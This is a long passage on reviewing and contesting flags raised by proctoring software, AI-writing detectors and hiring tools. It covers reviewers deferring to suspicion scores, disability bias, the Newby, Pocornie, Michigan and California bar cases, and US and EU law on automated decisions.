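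A college can have reviewers judge a clip independently and still use the software's alert. The reviewer should first see the exam rules and any permissions the student has, then watch the clip without seeing the suspicion score or the type of flag. Clips of students the software didn't flag should be mixed in. The reviewer writes down what the student is doing and whether it breaks a rule, and only then sees the alert. The reviewer can change the verdict after that, but must point to something on the video and keep the first answer on file. If many verdicts change from "no violation" to "violation" without new evidence, the reviewers are deferring to the score.

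The order of the queue can also reveal the score. *Argus* (2026) describes a tool that looks for AI use in programming coursework and ranks students by score so that staff can get through many cases. In spring 2026 the staff faced 7,769 submissions, so some ranking was unavoidable. But a reviewer who works down a ranked list knows that the first case is supposed to be the worst. The college can instead use the score to choose which cases to review and then shuffle them. It can also hide names and identity documents when reviewers only need to judge what happened on the video, although they may still guess a student's nationality from a face or an accent.

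### What counts as corroboration

Duolingo's revised guidelines work because they tell proctors to look for evidence besides the alert, but they still let proctors count unusual body and eye movements as that evidence. Corroborating evidence should be something an honest person with atypical habits is unlikely to produce.

| Alert | Corroborates it | Doesn't corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-typing | A phone or notes in use on the video | Irregular typing, or a second program's typing score |
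| Looking away | A visible note that matches the answer | Head turns, pauses or fidgeting |
| Missing face | An empty chair | A low face detection score |
| Voice in the room | Another person giving answers | The student reading aloud |

If the reviewer finds nothing in the middle column, the case ends. This will let some cheaters go, including anyone who keeps a phone carefully out of view. A college that finds this unacceptable should change the exam, because lowering the standard of evidence would put restless students at risk without catching careful cheaters.

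### Training reviewers on disability

ProctorU told the senators that its proctors can tell behavior related to disabilities from attempts to get around the rules. EFF pointed out that the company did not explain how it trains them. Proctors may not be able to make this distinction in the way the company describes. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* notes that it is unclear whether any behavior reliably reveals a lie, though police, judges and jurors still rely on such cues.

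Most people already hold these beliefs when they start reviewing flags. When Lim and colleagues asked 713 observers why they had judged a truthful speaker as honest or deceptive, 28 percent mentioned gaze aversion and 15 percent mentioned repetitive movements. Observers became less suspicious when they learned that a speaker might be autistic, but they still rated the autistic speakers as less competent.

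Training should first teach reviewers that looking away and fidgeting are not signs of lying. It should then show recordings of honest people rocking, muttering, using a magnifier or leaving to take medication, ideally chosen and explained by disabled people whom the college pays. Reviewers shouldn't try to diagnose anyone, or conclude that a student who "doesn't look autistic" must be cheating. No study seems to have tested whether such training improves proctors' decisions, so a college should measure the effect.

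### Planting alerts and limiting the workload

Duolingo's method of attaching fake alerts to sessions whose results are final is a good way to measure how often reviewers accept false alerts, and a college or vendor could use it routinely. It should also include recordings of staged cheating, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting every alert. The honest recordings should include disabled volunteers from the college's own trials, to show whether reviewers accept more false alerts against disabled test-takers.

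A single decision rarely proves anything about a reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about lawsuits, which may concern one decision even though establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. Planting fake alerts among the real ones provides more data. If reviewers reject 90 of 100 planted alerts, their true rejection rate is probably between 82 and 95 percent. This is precise enough to assess a team but not to compare individual reviewers, who would each see only a few. Reviewers should know that some alerts are fake, but not which ones. Telling them is fairer and may make them more careful.

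Careful review takes staff time, which has to be budgeted for. If each of California's 3,190 flags from the October 2020 bar exam took ten minutes, review would take about 530 hours, or more than a week's work for each of ten people. An examiner should estimate this before the exam and set the flagging threshold so that staff can review every flag properly. If there are still too many, the examiner should review a random selection and delete the rest, since an unreviewed flag left on a student's file may bias how someone reads the next one. Speed targets for reviewers are a bad idea because accepting a flag is often quicker than working out an innocent explanation.

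Hiring needs a different rule, because the applicants with the lowest scores most need review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of software that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100, and identifies the main risk as rating applicants below their actual suitability. A recruiter who watches only the high scorers will never discover that mistake. Employers should have someone rate a random sample of the rejected interviews without seeing the scores, and stop using the software if many of those applicants turn out to be good.

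Instructors can use cleared flags to adjust the system's settings. The University of Iowa's *Sample Messages Gentle Reminder* offers instructors a letter for a student whose high suspicion level came from noise in the room. The letter tells the student that the instructor doesn't believe there was misconduct and asks for a quiet, private location next time. This is considerate, but a student who shares a small apartment with children may get the same letter after every exam. If reviewers keep clearing flags caused by noise, the instructor should reduce the weight given to sound.

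## Contesting a flag

If a reviewer upholds a wrong flag, the flagged person has to object or accept the penalty. Four disputes show what can happen next: the violation notices after California's online bar exam, Robin Pocornie's complaint about Proctorio in Amsterdam, an autistic student's successful suit against Adelphi University in New York, and a disabled student's suit against the University of Michigan.

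### Notice

A notice should give people what they need to answer it, including the rule at issue, the flagged moment in the recording or passage in the essay, the possible penalty and the deadline. It should arrive before anyone decides the case. The State Bar of California told 432 bar applicants that its notice was not a finding and that they could respond in writing, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. But they had only 10 days to respond, and some notices had no signature or date. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the applicants, asked, "How do you have 10 days from nothing?" Another lawyer, Megan Zavieh, said that notices with reasons like "You looked outside of the webcam" left her clients with no idea what they had supposedly done.

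One applicant, Reginald Dulaney, got a notice for using an electronic device. His laptop had crashed during the first essay question, and he had made calls of 48 minutes and two hours to get help from the bar and ExamSoft, the software company. He does seem to have used a phone, but ExamSoft's own call records could have shown why.

Joyce told the ABA Journal that the bar had sent the notices without anyone reviewing the flagged files, but the bar said its staff had reviewed them. Since the bar later dropped 379 of the 432 notices, either nobody had reviewed the files or the first reviewers applied a much lower standard than the later ones.

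Adelphi University decided against Orion Newby before giving him notice. Newby, a first-year student in a support program for autistic students, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the program. According to the court's ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the professor gave the essay a zero and met Newby three days later. The professor then reported him, citing a score of 100 percent from Turnitin's AI detector, and Newby sent written objections the same day. On December 3, the academic integrity officer told him that the professor had found him responsible and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

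The professor had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. He wrote to Newby that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". A student who finds confrontation difficult, or who takes an official letter literally, might well stop after the first objection.

Rejected job applicants often don't learn that there is anything to contest. D.K., the Deaf applicant to Intuit, received a rejection and generic advice, and the companies still dispute that any software scored her.

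### Seeing the evidence

Few people can explain a glance from two months earlier without seeing the video. Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020) reported that applicants facing a sanction could watch the video to prepare for a hearing if the bar classed their violation as "disputable". They had already sent their first reply by then, apparently without having seen the video.

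A flagged student should get the video with the first notice, including several minutes on either side of the flag, because someone who looks down every half minute throughout an exam looks less suspicious than someone who looks down once, just before a correct answer. The student also needs the log, the settings in force that day, any later changes to them, and the reviewers' notes. A blind student needs a log that works with a screen reader and a written description of the video. The college should make sure the vendor keeps all of this until the last appeal deadline has passed.

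This file shows what the student did, but it doesn't help much with a complaint that the software works badly for a whole group, because the evidence for that is in other people's records.

### Explaining and replying

A flagged person should be able to choose whether to explain in writing or in person, and to bring an adviser. In the Michigan case, the student's complaint lists distress during oral confrontation among the traits that others may misread as dishonesty. Flagged people also shouldn't have to name a diagnosis if a plain account, such as "I look down to think", explains the conduct. Disclosing a disability may get them a more sympathetic hearing, but they should decide whether to do so.

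The institution made the accusation, so it should have to prove it. Many colleges require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the accusation is more likely true than not. The California bar requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard that courts usually explain as meaning the accusation is highly probable. In the invented exam where 30 percent of flagged students had cheated, a flag alone would not meet even the lower standard.

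Turnitin's percentage is the share of a text that its detector classifies as AI-written, so Newby's score of 100 percent doesn't mean a 100 percent chance that the classification is right. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance that it was AI-written at zero. Those results are also weak evidence, since free detectors make many errors in both directions, but the professor relied on the same kind of evidence.

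The University of Michigan case involves a different use of AI as evidence. Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation* describes a lawsuit by a student, identified as Jane Doe, who has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders and denies using AI for papers in an introductory Great Books course. A graduate instructor accused her three times. She says he gave an AI program her outline and instructor feedback, then treated the similarity between its output and her paper as proof that she had used AI. She argues in her complaint that this reasoning is circular. The university declined to comment on the case.

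If that is what happened, the objection is sound. An AI given a student's outline will cover the same points in much the same order whether or not the student used AI. The instructor could have tested the method by giving the AI outlines from students who wrote their papers under supervision. If those papers resembled the AI's versions just as closely, the similarity would not be evidence of who wrote Doe's.

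### When the burden of proof moves

Robin Pocornie, the student who needed a lamp, had to show that Proctorio's software treated her differently because she is Black. During the 2020–21 academic year, it failed several times to find her face when she logged in to exams at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that gives non-binding rulings on discrimination.

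In an interim ruling in December 2022, described in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), the Institute accepted that she had no effective way to examine the software, so under EU case law she could rely on more general data. Research showed that face detection often works worse on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble. Together these facts created a presumption of discrimination, which VU then had to disprove. It was the first time anyone had persuaded the Institute to presume discrimination by an algorithm. VU pointed to a study that Proctorio had commissioned, but the study wasn't public, and VU's own data didn't compare her adequately with other students. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide better evidence.

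In October 2023 the Institute rejected the VU student's main claim, that the software was biased against her skin color. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports that VU had shown she had no more login problems than other students. The Institute attributed her problems to an unstable internet connection or her glasses. It limited the ruling to her case and thought it "entirely possible" that Proctorio or similar software could discriminate in another situation. According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Institute also did not fault VU for failing to test the software for bias beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information.

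One student's login record is a poor test of whether software is biased. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software fails to find a lighter face in 5 percent of logins and a darker face in 15 percent. Over eight logins, a student with darker skin would still have about a two-in-three chance of at most one failure, compared with 94 percent for a student with lighter skin. Their records would usually look alike despite the threefold difference in risk. VU's comparison could show whether Pocornie had unusual trouble, but it was much weaker evidence of whether the detector was worse for Black students in general.

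She did win on how VU handled her complaint. The university took seven months to deal with it, a delay that the Institute found discriminatory, according to Ad Valvas. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam says more mildly that it did not handle the complaint with sufficient care, apologizes and promises to review its procedures.

### Hearing and appeal

An appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision. Newby requested an appeal on December 5, 2024, pointing out that he had had no adviser and no fair hearing. Two days later, the integrity officer who had issued the decision refused the request, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

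On January 28, 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In such cases, New York courts review only whether a private college acted without a sound basis or failed to substantially follow its own rules, and Marber found both. The professor's email had undermined his own accusation. Adelphi's conduct code entitled students to an adviser and a meaningful chance to be heard, but Newby had no adviser and the officer hadn't considered the results from the other detectors. The same person also decided both the case and the appeal, which defeated the purpose of an appeal.

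The point about the email is the most debatable. The professor advised Newby to tell the officer that his essay "was not written with AI", which can be read as a retraction or as a kind teacher explaining how to get a proper hearing. The procedural faults would remain under either reading.

Marber did not decide whether Newby wrote the essay, whether Turnitin's detector is reliable, or whether Adelphi discriminated against him because of his autism. Despite its name, the Supreme Court of Nassau County is a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow the decision. Other students can still learn from it to look first at their college's own handbook.

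California's bar exam rules are more detailed. The State Bar of California's *2024 Chapter 6 Notice Guidelines Administrative Hearings*, which apply the rules as amended in June 2025, put the burden of proof for both the violation and the sanction on the bar. An applicant who requests a hearing gets one within 90 days, before a panel of the bar's admissions staff. A lawyer may attend and advise the applicant but can't address the panel. The panel then has 30 days to issue its findings, and the applicant has 10 days to ask the Committee of Bar Examiners to review them. This gives applicants the fresh review that Adelphi's system lacked, though a case may take more than four months to reach the Committee.

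Applicants get no hearing for violations that the guidelines class as "indisputable", which include leaving the webcam's view outside scheduled breaks, having scratch paper within reach, and losing video or audio because of inadequate equipment. The penalty is a zero for that session and a referral to the bar's moral character unit. Yet an applicant suspected of getting help from someone during a remote exam, a worse offense, can ask for a hearing.

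A recording may well show whether someone left the camera's view, but it can't show whether they had permission or suddenly fell ill, and the bar's table of violations doesn't mention accommodations. An applicant with approval for restroom breaks ought to be safe, but would have no hearing to point out that someone had overlooked the approval. This category may also explain why Joyce told ABA Journal that the bar was denying people an appeal in January 2021, even though the bar had described an appeal route up to the California Supreme Court.

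Penalties should normally wait until the appeal is over. In California, the bar initially said it would hold the scores of applicants who contested a notice and wouldn't let them take the next exam. Several law school deans objected, and the bar later let those applicants register. At Michigan, Doe says the college kept its sanctions in place while it paused her appeal for a civil rights review. She could resubmit her essays, but the instructor who had accused her would grade them. The university could easily have assigned a different grader.

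### Taking the case outside

An outside body can be more independent than any internal appeal, but using one usually costs more. According to a news story reposted by Resource Assistance USA (2026), Newby's family spent six figures on legal fees to overturn a finding whose immediate penalty was a workshop. The case took 14 months from accusation to ruling.

Doe must give up her anonymity to contest her discipline in court. Michigan had put her on disciplinary probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued in February 2026, claiming violations of disability law and of her right to due process. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that Judge Laurie Michelson refused on July 28 to let her sue under a pseudonym. Doe had argued that linking her name to an accusation of cheating and to her mental health would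 injure her reputation, and that the accusation would affect her ability to practice as a doctor. Michelson found the injury to Doe's reputation speculative, ruled that damage to her career wasn't a legally valid reason for anonymity, and noted that most students who challenge college discipline must use their own names. She based the order on the public's interest in open courts and did not decide whether Doe used AI, whether the university's evidence was sound, or whether Doe's disabilities affected how she wrote.

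A student who sues to clear a confidential college record may have to make the accusation public. Michelson's order cites an earlier case in which the court thought a protective order could keep a plaintiff's medical information private, but such an order doesn't hide the accusation.

California's applicants had signed waivers before the exam, which Joyce thought would discourage most of them from suing. The Dutch Institute charges nothing and doesn't require a lawyer, but it can't order anyone to comply. Still, a government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) cites an evaluation in which more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination led to measures.

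### American law

American students can contest a flag under disability law, the college's own rules and, at public universities such as Michigan, the constitutional right to due process, but they have no general right to contest an algorithm's output. The Rehabilitation Act covers colleges that receive federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers public and private colleges, as well as organizations that run licensing and admission tests. ADA regulations require a test to reflect a disabled person's ability and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. This gives a student a good argument against a penalty for using an approved magnifier, but a weaker one against a suspicion score that had no consequences.

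A student can use FERPA, the federal law on education records, to request the recording and log if the college or its vendor keeps them as part of her record. The college has up to 45 days to let her inspect them, which may be longer than she has to appeal, so she should ask for an extension of the appeal deadline when she makes the request.

In hiring, the ADA more specifically bars employers from using a test or selection criterion that screens out disabled people, or tends to, unless it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant has to show the screening effect, and the employer then has to justify the criterion. An applicant normally has 180 days to file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law.

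In 2022 the EEOC published guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software, including software that misjudges people with speech impairments. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. The removal made the law harder for applicants and employers to understand, but the guidance only interpreted the ADA, which still applies. An executive order in April 2025 also told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a rule's unequal effects rather than intent. Applicants may therefore have to rely more on private lawsuits and the states.

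Illinois human rights law now bans discriminatory uses of AI in hiring. An older state law on recorded interviews requires employers to explain beforehand how the AI works, get the applicant's consent, and delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks. An applicant who plans to complain is better off waiting to request deletion, because the video is evidence.

California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. Employers there must keep the tools' data for four years, so an applicant who finds out late that software rejected her may still be able to get the records. New York City's audit law gives a rejected applicant a notice about the tool but no right of appeal.

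Colorado's AI act of 2024 came closest to a proper appeals procedure. As passed, it entitled anyone turned down with the help of a high-risk system to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and continued to rework it, so applicants in Colorado need to check which of these rights the current text contains and when they take effect.

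### European law

EU law gives flagged people stronger grounds for a challenge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can generally demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. These rules could apply even when an instructor makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. An instructor who gives zeros to everyone with a suspicion score above 60 without opening the recordings would have trouble arguing that a human made the decision.

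People can also ask for a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. The Court ruled in 2017 that personal data includes a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. In 2025 it added that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A vendor that considers the method a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. The right to an explanation might have helped Pocornie, though the explanation would have covered only her own result.

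The AI Act classifies software that monitors students for forbidden behavior during tests as high-risk, along with software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The Act also provides a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right is unlikely to be much use until the high-risk classification takes effect.

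The Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, at work and in education. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines include recruitment in the ban but exclude software that only follows a student's eyes to detect forbidden material, since that doesn't infer an emotion. The ban therefore covers a program that marks a job applicant as nervous from her expression, but not one that counts her glances during an exam. Either program may flag someone with a tic.

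For removed posts, the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the whole route:

1. The platform gives the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation. Reduced visibility counts as a restriction, so the blind TikTok user whose followers stopped getting notifications might have a claim to one if TikTok limited her reach on purpose.
2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint.
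3. The user can then go to a certified outside body. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform normally pays the fees.
4. A court remains available throughout.

Small companies are exempt from most of this.

### What reversal rates can show

By the European Commission's count, platforms reversed about 30 percent of the roughly 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged through internal complaints in the DSA's first two years. Outside dispute-settlement bodies overturned a larger share in the first half of 2025, 52 percent of the decisions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed.

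Neither figure is the platforms' error rate, because people choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose a college imposes 1,000 penalties, 50 students appeal and 20 of them win. If the appeals are decided correctly, at least 20 penalties were wrong. But nobody has checked the other 950, so the share of wrong penalties could be anywhere between these limits:

a × r ≤ share wrong ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

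If a college issues 1,000 penalties, students appeal 5 percent of them, and 40 percent of those appeals succeed, then anywhere from 2 to 97 percent of the penalties could be wrong. To narrow that range, the college could have a new reviewer check a random 100 of the 950 unappealed cases. If 10 turned out to be wrong, the best estimate for all 1,000 would be about 115 wrong penalties, with a plausible range of roughly 67 to 187.

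The reversal rate also depends on who hears the appeal. At Adelphi, where the officer reviewed his own decision, a low rate would not have shown that his decisions were accurate. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the DSA's outside bodies, can decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the post. Such a reversal shows that the platform didn't cooperate, but not whether its original decision was wrong.

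Unusually, California staff re-examined all 432 notices, not just those whose recipients contested them hardest, and dropped 379 (88 percent). Reviewing every notice gives a much better measure of how poor the notices were, although some of the 379 recipients may have broken a rule, because the standard of proof was high.

Comparing groups by how many of their penalties are reversed can be misleading. Suppose a college wrongly penalizes 100 disabled students and 100 others. If 10 of the disabled students and 40 of the others appeal, and all of them win, the records will show four times as many reversals for the students without disabilities. A dean could conclude that the college judges disabled students more accurately, when those students were only less likely to appeal.

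There are good reasons to expect such a difference. An appeal may require disclosing a disability to the people who made the accusation, writing a persuasive letter within days, even while ill or exhausted, or arguing in person with someone in authority. Other obstacles affect everyone. Many people don't know that software was involved, and a penalty like Adelphi's workshop takes less time than fighting it. A student who accepts the penalty to end the matter may regret it later, because a second accusation often brings a heavier one.

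### Individual appeals and collective routes

Only an individual appeal can restore a particular student's grade, but it rarely changes the system because the decision covers one person's facts. Marber's order cleared Newby's record without requiring Adelphi to change its procedure for other students, and the ruling in Pocornie's case left open whether Proctorio works worse for Black students.

| Route | What it can change | What the affected person has to do | Main weakness |
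|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | One grade, score or post | Everything | Leaves the software as it was |
| Regulator | The practice of a whole institution or company | File a complaint, or nothing if the regulator starts the case | Slow, and priorities change with governments |
| Union or student council | The terms on which an institution uses the software | Take part, without disclosing anything | Few can speak for job applicants |
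| Audit | What buyers and the public know | Nothing | No duty to act on the result |
| Procurement terms | The product and the evidence the vendor must supply | Nothing | Depends on the buyer asking |

Regulators can obtain records that students never see. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus, and no student had to prove that a flag was false. The EEOC has similar powers over employers, though it decides which cases to pursue.

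Student councils have had less success in court. Councils at the University of Amsterdam sued in 2020 to stop the use of Proctorio, and lost both the case and the appeal. A court decides whether the software is lawful, but in negotiations a council can ask for smaller changes, such as switching off the gaze metric. German works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a stronger position. Employers need their agreement to guidelines for selecting staff, and a 2021 law clarified that this includes guidelines drawn up with AI.

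Rejected applicants can also sue together. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens applications for many employers, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claims proceed as a collective action. One applicant can't tell from a single rejection whether the software rejects some kinds of people more often, but a few hundred applicants with a court order for the vendor's data could find out.

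The easiest time to make flags contestable is during procurement, because the buyer has the most power before it signs. A college can require the vendor to supply error rates for each new version, keep the log and settings for every flag, and hand over a student's complete file within five days of a request. It can also require the right to exempt one student from one detector, and to end the contract without a penalty if its own trial finds that the software can't detect some students. With those terms, VU would not have had to rely on a study that the Institute couldn't read.
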